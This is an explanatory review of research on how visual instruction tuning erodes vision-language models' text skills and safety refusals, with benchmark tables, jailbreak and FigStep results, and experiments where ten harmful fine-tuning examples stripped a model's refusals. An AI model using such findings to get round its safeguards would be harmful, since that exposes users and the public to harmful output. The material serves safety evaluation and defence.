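# Loss of text-only skills and safety refusals after visual instruction tuning

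## How a language model is taught to use images, and how the losses are measured

A vision-language model is a language model joined to an image encoder and trained to answer questions about pictures as well as text. Its builders usually start with a finished text-only model, called the backbone, attach the encoder, and train the combination on images paired with instructions and answers. This training is called visual instruction tuning, and it usually changes the backbone's weights. Even without an image in the prompt, the new model may then do worse on text tasks that the backbone handled well and lose some of its safety refusals, the trained behaviour of declining harmful requests.

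Most of the early results date from 2023 and 2024, but *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) still found losses when it compared recent models from the Qwen, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision families with text-only counterparts. The losses were mostly on tasks with strict rules about the form of the answer.

### The LLaVA-1.5 recipe

Much of the research relies on one model family, LLaVA. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced it in April 2023, and *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) followed in October with a revised version, LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA-1.5's training data are public, and the larger version trains in about a day on eight A100 GPUs, so other groups can repeat the whole procedure and change one part at a time. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*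 (2026) still uses the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, with the original settings, in some of its experiments.

The model has three parts. The image encoder comes from CLIP, a system trained beforehand to match pictures with captions. It takes an image 336 pixels square, cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels (24 rows of 24, so 576 patches) and produces a list of numbers, a vector, for each patch. The backbone is Vicuna v1.5, a chat model built on Meta's Llama 2, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Between them sits the projector, a small two-layer network that converts each patch vector into a vector of the same length as the ones the backbone uses for words. In the original LLaVA the projector was a single matrix W:

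H = W · g(X)

Here X is the image, g is the encoder, and H is the resulting sequence of "visual words". The backbone then processes H and the text of the question as one sequence.

Training adjusts the model to give higher probability to the correct answer, token by token, given the image and the instruction. Only the answer's tokens count towards the training loss. Both stages of the recipe use this objective, but they update different sets of weights.

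Stage 1 trains only the projector and keeps the encoder and the backbone frozen. It uses 558,000 captioned images in batches of 256, or roughly 2,200 updates. Liu and colleagues compare the same step in the original LLaVA to "training a compatible visual tokenizer for the frozen LLM". A tokenizer is the component that turns raw text into units a language model can process.

In stage 2, training updates the projector and the whole backbone together, while the encoder stays frozen. One pass through 665,000 examples in batches of 128 makes about 5,200 updates, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. About 158,000 of the examples are conversations, descriptions and reasoning about images, which GPT-4 wrote from captions and object positions without access to the pictures. About 310,000 come from academic question-answering sets and train the model to reply with a word, a phrase or the letter of a multiple-choice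 option. Another 40,000, or 6%, are text-only conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of users' chats with ChatGPT.

Only stage 2 can change how the model handles plain text. A prompt without an image skips the encoder and projector and goes straight into the backbone. Stage 1 leaves the backbone's weights unchanged, so the same text prompt gives the same output probabilities as before. Stage 2 changes those weights, which process every prompt, with or without an image. The training objective penalises worse arithmetic or a lost refusal only if some training example exercises that behaviour.

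### Forgetting and how to measure it

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier ability because training on a new task changes the weights that supported it. Srivastava, Harun and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multimodal Large Language Models Using Continual Learning*, treat the making of a vision-language model as a plain case of it, with text as the first task and images as the second. They measure the damage by subtraction:

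forgetting = backbone's score − vision-language model's score, on the same text test

A positive number is a loss and a negative number is a gain. If the backbone scores 60 and the vision-language model scores 52, the loss is 8 points in absolute terms and 13% in relative terms. Papers report both, and the same point loss looks much worse in relative terms when the starting score was low. Srivastava and colleagues combine tests with the harmonic mean, which a collapse on one test lowers more than it would a simple average. For example, scores of 60 and 20 have a simple average of 40 but a harmonic mean of 30.

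The subtraction is reliable only if the baseline is the language model as it was just before image training. For LLaVA-1.5, that backbone is known and public. For many newer models, the developer may have trained the language part further before adding images, so Choi and colleagues use their text-only counterparts as points of comparison without assuming they are the immediate predecessors. Any further training can also change a score, so a drop does not by itself show that the images caused it. A fair control is a model that received more training on text alone, and the same study includes one.

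Forgetting in this sense can only happen to skills learned in an earlier stage of training. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) reports an experiment with no earlier stage, in which image and text data were mixed from the beginning. The experiment held text at 250 billion tokens and added between zero and 75 billion tokens of multimodal data, at six model sizes from 71 million to 3 billion parameters. Average accuracy over 16 text benchmarks stayed about the same. This suggests that the order of training causes much of the loss, though these are small models, and an average can hide losses on single tasks.

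### Two safety questions

Safety studies usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse, or that it answers harmfully. A lower rate is safer, so a loss of safety means that the vision-language model has a higher rate than the original language model.

The two halves of that definition are not equivalent. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the VLGuard dataset, mainly counts a success whenever the reply contains none of a fixed list of refusal phrases, so even a rambling, useless answer counts. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a classifier to judge whether the reply's content is harmful. Success rates are therefore comparable only between models scored by the same grader, not across the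 two papers.

A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so researchers also test for over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests that look harmful. XSTest, a common set of such requests, includes an ordinary programming question about how to kill a Python process.

Because the backbone and the vision-language model both accept text, a researcher can give them the same harmful request without an image and compare their responses. If the backbone refuses and the vision-language model complies, training has removed or weakened the backbone's refusal.

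A harmful request can also include an image. The image itself may be harmful, a harmless image may accompany a harmful instruction, or the image may show the harmful instruction as written text, as in the FigStep attack. The backbone accepts only text, so there is no earlier score to compare with. A high attack success rate may reflect forgetting, but it could equally be because the backbone learned its refusals from text alone and they never covered images. Even a model that had only gone through stage 1, which leaves the backbone's weights unchanged, could fail this way. Restoring the backbone's old behaviour on text may therefore not make the model safer with images, and the text refusals may still be missing after safety training on images.

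### The remedies

Text replay mixes text-only examples into the multimodal training to preserve the language model's existing skills. LLaVA-1.5 already does this on a small scale, since text-only ShareGPT conversations make up 6% of its instruction-tuning data. Srivastava and colleagues point out that the developers of many open language models have not released the original training data. Text replay for those models must therefore use substitute data, which may not cover the right skills.

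Freezing keeps some or all of the backbone's weights fixed. Full freezing protects text behaviour completely, for the reason given above for stage 1, but Lee and colleagues note that early models built this way had difficulty reaching the best performance on images. Some designs add trainable modules to make up for this, but Irawan, Fuadi and colleagues (2026) object in *LinguDistill* that the extra parameters increase the resources needed to run the model. They prefer to let the backbone change and then restore its language ability through training, with the original, frozen copy as the teacher.

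LoRA leaves the original weight matrices fixed and learns a small correction to each. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, so for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Builders hope that a smaller change will overwrite less of what the model has already learned. Unlike freezing the model, LoRA can still change how it handles text, because the correction normally applies to every input. Builders also often add the correction permanently to the weights when training ends.

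Weight merging combines two trained models of the same architecture, number by number:

θ = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

If a weight is 0.80 in model A and 0.50 in model B, then with α = 0.9 the merged weight is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.77. The same formula applies to every weight the two models share. Trying another α requires new tests but no retraining. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) describes an early version of the method, which merges a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (Takmaz, Bylinina and Dotlačil, 2025) merges a multimodal model with a text-only one. Lee and colleagues merge two vision-language models, one tuned for safety and one for conversation. The effect of merging is hard to predict because averaging the weights does not average the models' behaviour.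 Irawan and colleagues doubt that a lost ability can always be isolated in the weights and restored.

### Two early warnings

The loss of text-only skills and the loss of safety refusals were both documented in 2023. *PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google model for controlling robots and answering questions about images, built on the company's PaLM language models. The researchers ran 21 text benchmarks on the original PaLM models and on the finished PaLM-E models. Four of the benchmarks tested language generation, where the model has to produce the answer itself, and 17 tested language understanding.

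| PaLM-E size (parameters) | Generation, before → after | Relative change | Understanding, before → after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 32.4 → 4.1 | −87.3% | 64.7 → 55.0 | −15.0% |
| 84 billion | 47.8 → 18.4 | −61.6% | 72.3 → 69.2 | −4.3% |
| 562 billion | 53.8 → 51.7 | −3.9% | 78.2 → 78.5 | +0.4% |

The smallest model's score on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can finish a passage with the right word, fell from 57.8 to 1.4. Srivastava and colleagues apply the 87% figure to all 21 benchmarks in one passage, but it covers only the four generation tests.

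The results suggest that size strongly protects text skills, as Driess and colleagues conclude, but there is only one model at each size, and the smallest also had a smaller image encoder than the others. The training mixture was also harsh on text skills, since only 0.5% of it was plain text. The largest model's result is in any case little reassurance about LLaVA-1.5, which has only 7 or 13 billion parameters. Versions of PaLM-E with a frozen backbone scored the same as PaLM on text, as expected, but did worse on images than the unfrozen versions. At 12 billion parameters, the frozen model scored 70.3 on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, while the unfrozen one scored 76.2.

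Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) warned that fine-tuning can weaken refusals in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, for one pass on ordinary datasets meant only to make a model more useful. Before and after, they gave it 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories and had GPT-4 grade each reply from 1 to 5. The share of replies with the worst grade rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after training on Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% after training on Dolly, both sets of text instructions. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after training on Alpaca.

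They also attached a CLIP encoder to the Llama model and trained it on LLaVA-Instruct, the image conversations from the first LLaVA. The rate rose from 0% to 18.8%, the largest rise of the three for that model. They used the batch size and learning rate from stage 2 of LLaVA-1.5, so this was very nearly the standard recipe. More aggressive settings did more damage in their tests on Alpaca. Mixing examples of refusals into the Alpaca data only partly helped GPT-3.5 Turbo. With 500 of them, the rate was 19.7%, still well above where it started.

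Qi and colleagues do not determine the cause. The model may simply forget its refusals, or helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict, so that training on data in which every request gets an obliging answer makes the model more obliging in general. A dataset that seems harmless may also contain a few harmful examples. In another of their experiments, training on ten openly harmful examples, repeated five times, raised the Llama model's rate of harmful responses from 0.3% to 50%. Those ten examples were the entire training set, so the result does not show whether a few harmful examples among hundreds of thousands of ordinary ones would matter. Testing that requires a filtered training set.

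## Text-only skills: vision-language models compared with their own backbones

NVIDIA released the NVLM family of vision-language models in 2024. The accompanying paper, *NVLM* (Dai, Lee and colleagues, 2024), compares several open models with their backbones on four text tests: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems), MATH (harder mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The table gives each model's change from its backbone, in points.

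| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VILA-1.5 40B | −2.2 | −11.1 | −5.0 | −9.2 | −6.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | −1.7 | −1.2 | −10.5 | −11.6 | −6.3 |
| InternVL-2 76B | −3.5 | −5.9 | −8.5 | −10.4 | −6.7 |
| Llama 3-V 70B and 405B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NVLM-D 72B | −0.3 | +1.8 | +13.4 | +2.4 | +4.3 |

The paper gives InternVL-2's loss as 6.7, but the model's four separate scores average to a loss of 7.1. Llama 3-V's losses are zero because Meta kept the backbone frozen. Among the three models that got worse, MMLU scores fell by less than 4 points and programming scores by 9 to 12, so testing only MMLU would have missed most of the decline.

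LLaVA-OneVision and NVLM-D share a backbone, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, and both had text replay in their training. Dai and colleagues attribute the difference in their text-only results to the quality of the text. They collected public sets of general, mathematical and programming instructions, had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini improve the answers, and removed prompts that appear in the tests. They also trained on a large amount of mathematics with images. The gain on MATH alone accounts for more than three quarters of NVLM-D's average gain, so the model seems to have learned new mathematics as well as retaining what it knew. The comparison doesn't include a copy of Qwen2 trained only on the improved text. Such a copy might have scored higher than NVLM-D, which would mean that training on images did reduce text-only performance.

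### What freezing costs

Dai and colleagues also tested freezing the backbone in NVLM-X, a variant that reads images through extra layers inserted between the backbone's own. A gate closes those layers when the prompt has no image, so freezing the backbone leaves its text behaviour unchanged. At 72 billion parameters, the frozen version matched the unfrozen one on VQAv2's questions about photographs (85.3 against 85.2) but did worse on tests that required reading text or diagrams. It scored 76.2 against 82.9 on charts, 76.4 against 82.9 on documents, and 722 against 828 on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images. The unfrozen version, trained with text replay, still beat its backbone by 2.5 points on the text tests, so in this case freezing weakened image skills without any benefit on text.

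Freezing the backbone lowers image-test scores far more in a LLaVA-style design, where the projector is the only new part. *VILA* (2023), an earlier NVIDIA study, reports an average of 13.4 on four image tests when only the projector was trained during instruction tuning, and 66.8 when the backbone was trained too.

### Captions, web pages and text replay

*VILA* is mainly about the choice of training data. The researchers started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which scored 46.0% on MMLU. Before visual instruction tuning, they added a stage that trained the backbone on about 25 million web images and their accompanying text.

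With short captions, about 23 tokens per image, the finished model scored 28.8% on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%. That was a loss of 17.2 points. With web pages in which images sit among paragraphs, about 123 tokens per image, it scored 40.7%, a loss of 5.3 points. Splitting the same pages into separate pairs, each with one image and its matching passage, lowered the score to 32.4%. Most of the benefit therefore came from keeping the text continuous rather than from the longer passages.

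Adding one million text-only instructions to the instruction-tuning stage raised the web-page model's MMLU score to 51.4%. A Llama 2 trained on the same instructions without images scored 51.2%, so the loss had disappeared. Average accuracy on the image tests also rose, from 68.7% to 71.0%. The researchers concluded that the text skills had been "temporarily hidden, but not forgotten". This is plausible, because a million examples are few compared with the trillions of tokens from which a language model first learns its facts. But MMLU was the only text test in these comparisons of training data. VILA-1.5, a later model from the same line, lost 2.2 points on MMLU and 11.1 on arithmetic in the NVLM comparison.

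### The disagreement over LLaVA-1.5

Published results disagree on whether LLaVA-1.5, the most studied model, lost text-only skills. Zong and colleagues measured a large loss on MMLU, from 48.55 for the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna to 36.52 for the LLaVA-1.5 built from it. At 13 billion parameters, the score fell from 54.54 to 44.72. Ordinary chat quality, measured with AlpacaEval, barely changed, going from 62.50 to 61.50 for the smaller model and from 63.16 to 63.33 for the larger. The safety training that the group later added to the smaller model left its MMLU score almost unchanged, at 36.44.

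Ratzlaff, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning*, compared the same two 7-billion-parameter models and found a small gain on MMLU, from 48.62 to 49.36. Of their eight text tests, only GSM8K showed a clear loss, from 20.1 to 16.7. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose from 59.9 to 68.3. To find out why, the researchers examined 60 CommonsenseQA questions that a vision-language model had answered correctly and its backbone had not. They judged that 60% of these depended on something a picture could show, such as where cars usually travel at very high speeds.

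The backbone made a large difference. LLaVA-1.6 built on Mistral did worse than Mistral on seven of the eight tests, and fell from 66.0 to 59.7 on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage. LLaVA-1.6 built on Vicuna did not show this pattern. Ratzlaff and colleagues suggest that stronger language models lose more, though two backbones are weak evidence for a rule. *WINGS* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) adds a third, Qwen1.5. After training on the same image data, Vicuna went from 51.18 to 51.12 on MMLU, while the stronger Qwen1.5 fell from 60.86 to 50.83. Another possible reason for the difference is that Vicuna had already learned from ShareGPT conversations, the source of LLaVA-1.5's own text replay.

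Srivastava and colleagues trained nine backbones with the LLaVA-1.5 recipe. Five lost text ability overall and four gained. On average, understanding improved by 0.15 points, while generation, measured by a single test (LAMBADA), fell by 5.31. The smallest model also lost heavily on two question-answering tests. Vicuna gained about 1 point on understanding and lost 2 on generation.

Srivastava and colleagues also found that backbones already tuned on text instructions lost less text-only skill. The plain 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia fell from 49.0 to 40.9 on LAMBADA, while the instruction-tuned version rose from 33.8 to 34.8. However, the tuned version started much lower, so it had less room to fall, and it still finished below the plain one.

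*Sight Beyond Text* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reported an average loss of only 0.17% over five text tests, but that figure covers only the models trained with LoRA. Training all the weights lowered Vicuna's score from 47.2 to 44.0 on MMLU and from 78.1 to 52.5 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The study used the original LLaVA recipe, with 80,000 instruction examples and an older Vicuna, so these results have little bearing on LLaVA-1.5. In its tests of truthfulness and moral judgement, training on the text of the image conversations, without the pictures, changed the scores about as much as training on the full data. Some of the apparent effect of images may therefore come from the style of the written answers.

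### How much the scoring matters

Three of these studies compare the same 7-billion-parameter pair, Vicuna v1.5 and LLaVA-1.5. Each cell below gives the backbone's score followed by the vision-language model's. RACE-High contains reading-comprehension questions from school exams, and OpenBookQA tests elementary science.

| Test | Ratzlaff and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Zong and colleagues |
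|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.6 → 49.4 | 51.2 → 51.1 | 48.6 → 36.5 |
| GSM8K | 20.1 → 16.7 | 25.2 → 23.7 | – |
| OpenBookQA | 33.0 → 36.0 | 77.1 → 73.3 | – |
| RACE-High | 41.6 → 42.8 | 58.7 → 53.2 | – |

Vicuna, the backbone of LLaVA-1.5, scores 33.0 on OpenBookQA in one study and 77.1 in another because the two studies gave the test differently. On both OpenBookQA and RACE-High, whether LLaVA-1.5 appears to have gained or lost relative to Vicuna also depends on how the test is given. The arithmetic loss is the only one found in both studies that measured it.

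Researchers commonly score multiple-choice questions in one of two ways. One compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options. The other lets the model write a reply and searches it for an answer. A model that knows the answer but writes it in an unexpected form loses marks only under the second method.

This could explain the 12-point loss that Zong and colleagues found. Their Vicuna score almost equals that of Ratzlaff and colleagues, so the questions were about equally hard for the backbone, but visual instruction tuning might have changed how LLaVA-1.5 replies. This explanation would also fit the LoRA version that Zong and colleagues tested, which scored 37.52, nearly as low as the fully trained model. If the training had erased knowledge, LoRA should have erased less because it is gentler. All this is inference, and testing one copy of LLaVA-1.5 with both scoring methods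 would settle it. So far, two groups have found its MMLU score intact and one has not, which makes a real loss of knowledge on that scale unlikely.

### Merging and Soft Targets

Ratzlaff and colleagues tried to repair the Mistral-based model by weight merging. They took the weights that image training had changed most and moved them part of the way back towards Mistral's. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, but the scores approach Mistral's as the merging strengthens.) At a strength of 0.1, the model's GSM8K score rose from 32.8 to 43.1, above Mistral's 39.5, and it regained about 70% of what it had lost on HellaSwag. At 0.5, it could barely use images, and its accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, fell from 55.1 to 14.1.

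The mild merge also improved three of five image scores. On MMBench, a multiple-choice image test, the score rose from 40.6 to 62.9. This may be another scoring effect. The same researchers scored the unmerged LLaVA-1.5 at 50.2 on MMBench, while Zhang and colleagues scored it at 63.2. A small change that gets a model to answer in the expected form could raise its score this much without improving its understanding of the pictures.

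Choi and colleagues had less success with newer models. They tried seven merging settings on Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, and none recovered the lost ability to follow instructions about the form of an answer. All but the two mildest settings did substantial further damage.

Srivastava and colleagues instead changed the training itself, using a method called Soft Targets. Normal training pushes the probability of the correct next token towards 1 and all the others towards 0. Soft Targets sets the target for the correct token to 1 − α and divides α equally among the rest of the vocabulary. With α = 0.01, the correct token has a target of 99%, and every alternative has a small share of the remaining 1%. They suspect that the low-ranked alternatives matter for generating text.

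They compared methods on Pythia 160M, the smallest of their backbones:

| Training method | Loss on text tests | Score on image tests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LLaVA-1.5 recipe | 7.83 | 5.29 |
| LoRA | 1.69 | 2.42 |
| Soft Targets, α = 0.01 | 2.83 | 10.57 |
| Soft Targets, α = 0.1 | 0.67 | 1.62 |

LoRA and Soft Targets at the higher α preserved more text ability but learned less about images. All of these image scores are very low, so the smallest model is a poor guide to practical ones. The result at 2.8 billion parameters is more encouraging. It was about 8 points better than the standard recipe on generation and 2 points better on understanding, with almost the same accuracy on images. However, Soft Targets did poorly when the researchers trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia on one kind of image task after another. It lost more text ability than ordinary training at every stage and,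 after the question-answering stage, had learned almost nothing about images.

### Attention shift

Two groups have examined attention as a possible cause of the losses. Attention is the mechanism that weights how much each earlier token influences the one a language model is processing. These weights add up to 1 across all the tokens, so more weight on an image leaves less for the text.

Zhang and colleagues took prompts with an image in the middle and measured, layer by layer, the share of attention on the text before the image and on the text after it. In models that kept their text skills, the two shares rose and fell together through the layers. In models that had lost them, the share for the later text followed a different pattern. The researchers define attention shift as 1 minus the correlation between the two curves, so it is 0 when the curves are perfectly correlated. Across more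 than 100 models, those with a larger shift tended to have worse text performance.

WINGS, a proposed remedy for this loss, adds two small attention modules beside the main one in every layer, one for the image and one for the text. A router sets how much each contributes. On Qwen1.5, WINGS scored 60.53 on MMLU, close to the backbone's 60.86, while ordinary training with the same image encoder gave 51.16. WINGS also beat ordinary training on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images (39.89 against 35.11). Its arithmetic score was only slightly higher (52.08 against 51.37) and stayed below the backbone's 56.77.

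This explanation is incomplete because Zhang and colleagues measured the attention shift on prompts with images, while the losses appear on prompts that have no image to draw attention away. The shift and the losses may share a cause without the shift producing the losses. Some of the benefit of WINGS may also come from its lower learning rate. The researchers trained its backbone at 2 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the standard LLaVA-1.5 rate, and their own tests show that lower rates protect text skills.

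### The attention sink and current models

Choi and colleagues' explanation also applies to plain text. Language models tend to place a large share of their attention on one early token, regardless of its meaning. This token, called the attention sink, takes up attention that would otherwise spread over irrelevant words. Choi and colleagues propose that image training weakens the sink, which makes the model less able to track exact wording and format.

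IFEval tests instruction following with 541 prompts containing rules that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a ban on commas. The table shows the difference between each model's IFEval score and that of a text-only counterpart.

| Model | Text-only counterpart | IFEval | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 8B | Qwen3-8B | −1.8 | −1.5 | +3.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Qwen3-8B | −5.4 | −2.1 | +1.6 |
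| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Qwen2-7B | −7.9 | −11.9 | −2.3 |
| InternVL3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | −8.9 | −12.5 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Qwen2.5-7B | −9.6 | −14.3 | −2.1 |
| Molmo2-O 7B | Olmo-3-7B | −18.7 | −42.7 | 0.0 |

Typical failures were small. One model cut a 1,200-word essay short, and another shortened the required phrase "My answer is maybe" to "My answer". The models kept their general knowledge, so a steady MMLU score is weak evidence that a model still follows instructions. It is also weak evidence that a model keeps its safety refusals, since Llama 2 Chat lost them in a later experiment but kept its text skills.

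The two models with the smallest losses share a backbone, Qwen3-8B, that rescales the vectors used to compute attention separately in each attention head (the units that calculate attention in parallel). Without this step, a small change in the weights has a larger effect where the inputs are large, and the inputs at the sink are often very large. To compare backbones before any image training, Choi and colleagues define a measure called Sink Strength:

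S = median of log(a / (1 − a))

Here a is the share of attention on the sink, and the median covers heads and tokens in the last ten or so layers. Qwen3-8B has S = 2.36, which corresponds to 91% of attention on the sink. For Qwen2.5-7B the value is 1.18, or 76%, and for Olmo-3 it is 0.24, or 56%. The researchers also prove a limit on how far the sink can weaken:

1 − a′ ≤ 1 / (1 + e^(G − B))

G is the value of log(a / (1 − a)) before image training, B is the largest change that training makes to the sink's lead over any other token, and a′ is the sink's share afterwards. With the median values for Qwen3-VL (G = 2.36, B = 2.06), at most about 42% of attention can go to other tokens. With the median values for Qwen2.5-VL (G = 1.18, B = 5.01), the limit is 98%, which is practically no protection.

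The six models rank in almost the same order by Sink Strength as on IFEval (a rank correlation of 0.97). Over 17 models the correlation is 0.88, but 13 of them have Qwen backbones. The measure also cannot distinguish between models that share a backbone. Ovis2-8B and InternVL3 are both built on Qwen2.5-7B, but Ovis2-8B scored 17.9 points below it and InternVL3 scored 8.9 points below.

It is much less certain that the weakened sink causes the loss. In a controlled experiment, Choi and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on images and another on text instructions alone. The sink weakened in the image-trained copy, where S fell from 0.41 to 0.20, but S stayed between 0.58 and 0.65 in the text-only copy. This is good evidence that image training weakens the sink and further text training does not. But the text-only copy also lost about 5 points on IFEval, so part of the loss occurs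 even without images. In the image-trained copy, most of the IFEval loss came in the first 1,000 steps, before the sink had weakened, and the score then partly recovered while the sink kept weakening. If the weakened sink were the direct cause, it should have appeared before the loss.

Adding the rescaling step to an already trained backbone did not work either. The altered Qwen2.5-3B scored 11 on IFEval at the first check during image training, compared with 59.9 for the original. The researchers think a model must train with the step from the beginning to benefit from it.

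Losses vary widely among current models. Molmo2-O, published in 2026, has the largest loss in the table. Its backbone rescales across a whole layer at once, which can leave individual heads with weak sinks. The Qwen3-VL models do much better. On IFEval, the 2-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions each score about 5 points below their text-only counterparts, and the 30-billion-parameter version scores 1.7 points above its counterpart.

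## Safety refusals in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, and the VLGuard dataset

Zong and colleagues gave the same harmful text-only requests to LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-v2 and their backbones, so any difference in replies between a model and its backbone comes from the changes to the backbone's weights. MiniGPT-v2, a 2023 model, uses the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat as its backbone, and its developers trained it with LoRA.

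The requests came from two test sets. AdvBench contains 500 harmful instructions, which the researchers gave once as written and once with a simple jailbreak, which is text added to get around refusals. XSTest contains 200 harmful questions and 250 harmless ones that look alarming. The table shows the percentage of requests each model answered. A request counted as answered if the reply contained none of the listed refusal phrases.

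| Model | AdvBench | AdvBench with jailbreak | XSTest, harmful | XSTest, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.28 | 69.42 | 9.5 | 74.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 6.45 | 78.27 | 26.5 | 91.2 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.38 | 49.81 | 5.5 | 75.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 2.12 | 74.23 | 10.0 | 85.2 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.00 | 7.50 | 3.0 | 68.4 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 19.04 | 22.50 | 16.5 | 88.8 |

All three vision-language models answered harmful requests more often than their backbone language models did. On plain AdvBench requests, the increase was largest for MiniGPT-v2, whose backbone had refused all of them. Vicuna's refusals were easy to bypass even before visual instruction tuning, since the jailbreak worked on the smaller version 69% of the time.

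The vision-language models also answered more of the harmless questions. For the smaller LLaVA-1.5 the two rises on XSTest were almost equal, at 17.2 points for harmless questions and 17.0 for harmful ones. The model may therefore still recognise harm and simply be readier to answer. Signal detection theory separates these two things with a measure of how well a judge tells two kinds of case apart:

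d′ = z(share of harmless questions answered) − z(share of harmful questions answered)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. The XSTest figures above give a d′ of 1.95 for the smaller Vicuna and 1.98 for the LLaVA-1.5 built on it, 2.28 and 2.33 for the larger pair, and 2.36 and 2.19 for Llama 2 Chat and MiniGPT-v2. The models distinguished harmful questions from harmless ones about as well as before, and most of the change was a greater tendency to answer both kinds. The calculation is rough because it treats every refusal phrase as a sign that the model classified the question as harmful.

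### Other graders and other models

Zong and colleagues graded the replies again with Llama-Guard, a classifier that judges whether a text is harmful. By this measure, the larger LLaVA-1.5 did almost as well as Vicuna on plain requests. Its AdvBench rate was 0.38% against Vicuna's 0.19%, a difference of about one request, and both models scored 1% on the harmful XSTest questions. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 still did worse than its backbone, at 6.9% against 2.5% on AdvBench and 11% against 1.5% on XSTest. MiniGPT-v2 reached 12.5% on AdvBench, against 2.1% for Llama 2 Chat. With the jailbreak, even the larger LLaVA-1.5 did clearly worse than Vicuna, at 82% against 65%.

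The researchers prefer the list of refusal phrases because Llama-Guard misses some harmful replies. For example, it passed a fake product review that LLaVA-1.5 had written on request. But the list counts a refusal as harmful when the model words it unexpectedly. The loss of safety in the two smaller models is fairly certain, since both methods detected it.

An independent study, *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues, 2024), compared LLaVA-1.5 13B, Qwen-VL-Chat and InternLM-XComposer2 with their backbone language models. The prompts were 40 questions on eight prohibited topics, plus 160 made by combining each question with each of four known jailbreaks. The vision-language models received every prompt twice, once with a related picture and once with a blank white one. The researchers themselves labelled all 1,800 replies as harmful, neutral, a refusal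 or not applicable.

All three vision-language models gave harmful replies more often than their backbones. For LLaVA-1.5, the difference was 27.5 points with jailbreaks and 6 points without. The direction of the result is more convincing than its size, because there were only 40 underlying questions and the labellers agreed only moderately (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.674, where 1 is perfect). A blank image also differs from no image, because the model still receives a full set of visual tokens. The related picture led to more harmful replies than the blank one with plain questions, but fewer with jailbreaks. Pantazopoulos and colleagues think forgetting is the most likely cause of the overall loss and suggest text replay as one remedy, but they tested neither idea.

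### Harmful examples in the training data

Qi and colleagues had left open whether a few harmful examples in a large training set would weaken refusals. Zong and colleagues ran Llama-Guard over LLaVA-1.5's training data to look for such examples. It flagged 247, about 0.04% of the total, including sexual material, insults to religions, references to drug abuse and jailbreak prompts. The true number is probably higher because the classifier misses some harmful examples.

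They then removed the flagged examples and retrained the models. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each version answered harmful XSTest questions than Vicuna did.

| Training | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, original data | +17.0 | +4.5 |
| LoRA, original data | +21.5 | +9.0 |
| All weights, flagged examples removed | +13.0 | +1.0 |
| LoRA, flagged examples removed | +12.0 | +5.0 |

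LoRA did more damage to safety than full fine-tuning, although it changes the model less. Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA learns more readily from a small number of examples, so it picked up more from the harmful ones. The 7-billion-parameter results fit this explanation, because the two methods did nearly equal damage without those examples, but a gap remained in the larger model.

Removing the data recovered about a quarter of the loss in the fully trained 7B model and over three quarters in the 13B model, though the 13B recovery amounts to only seven questions out of 200. The benefit depends on the grader. With Llama-Guard as the grader, the cleaned 7B model did worse than the original on plain AdvBench requests (9.4% against 6.9%) but better on XSTest.

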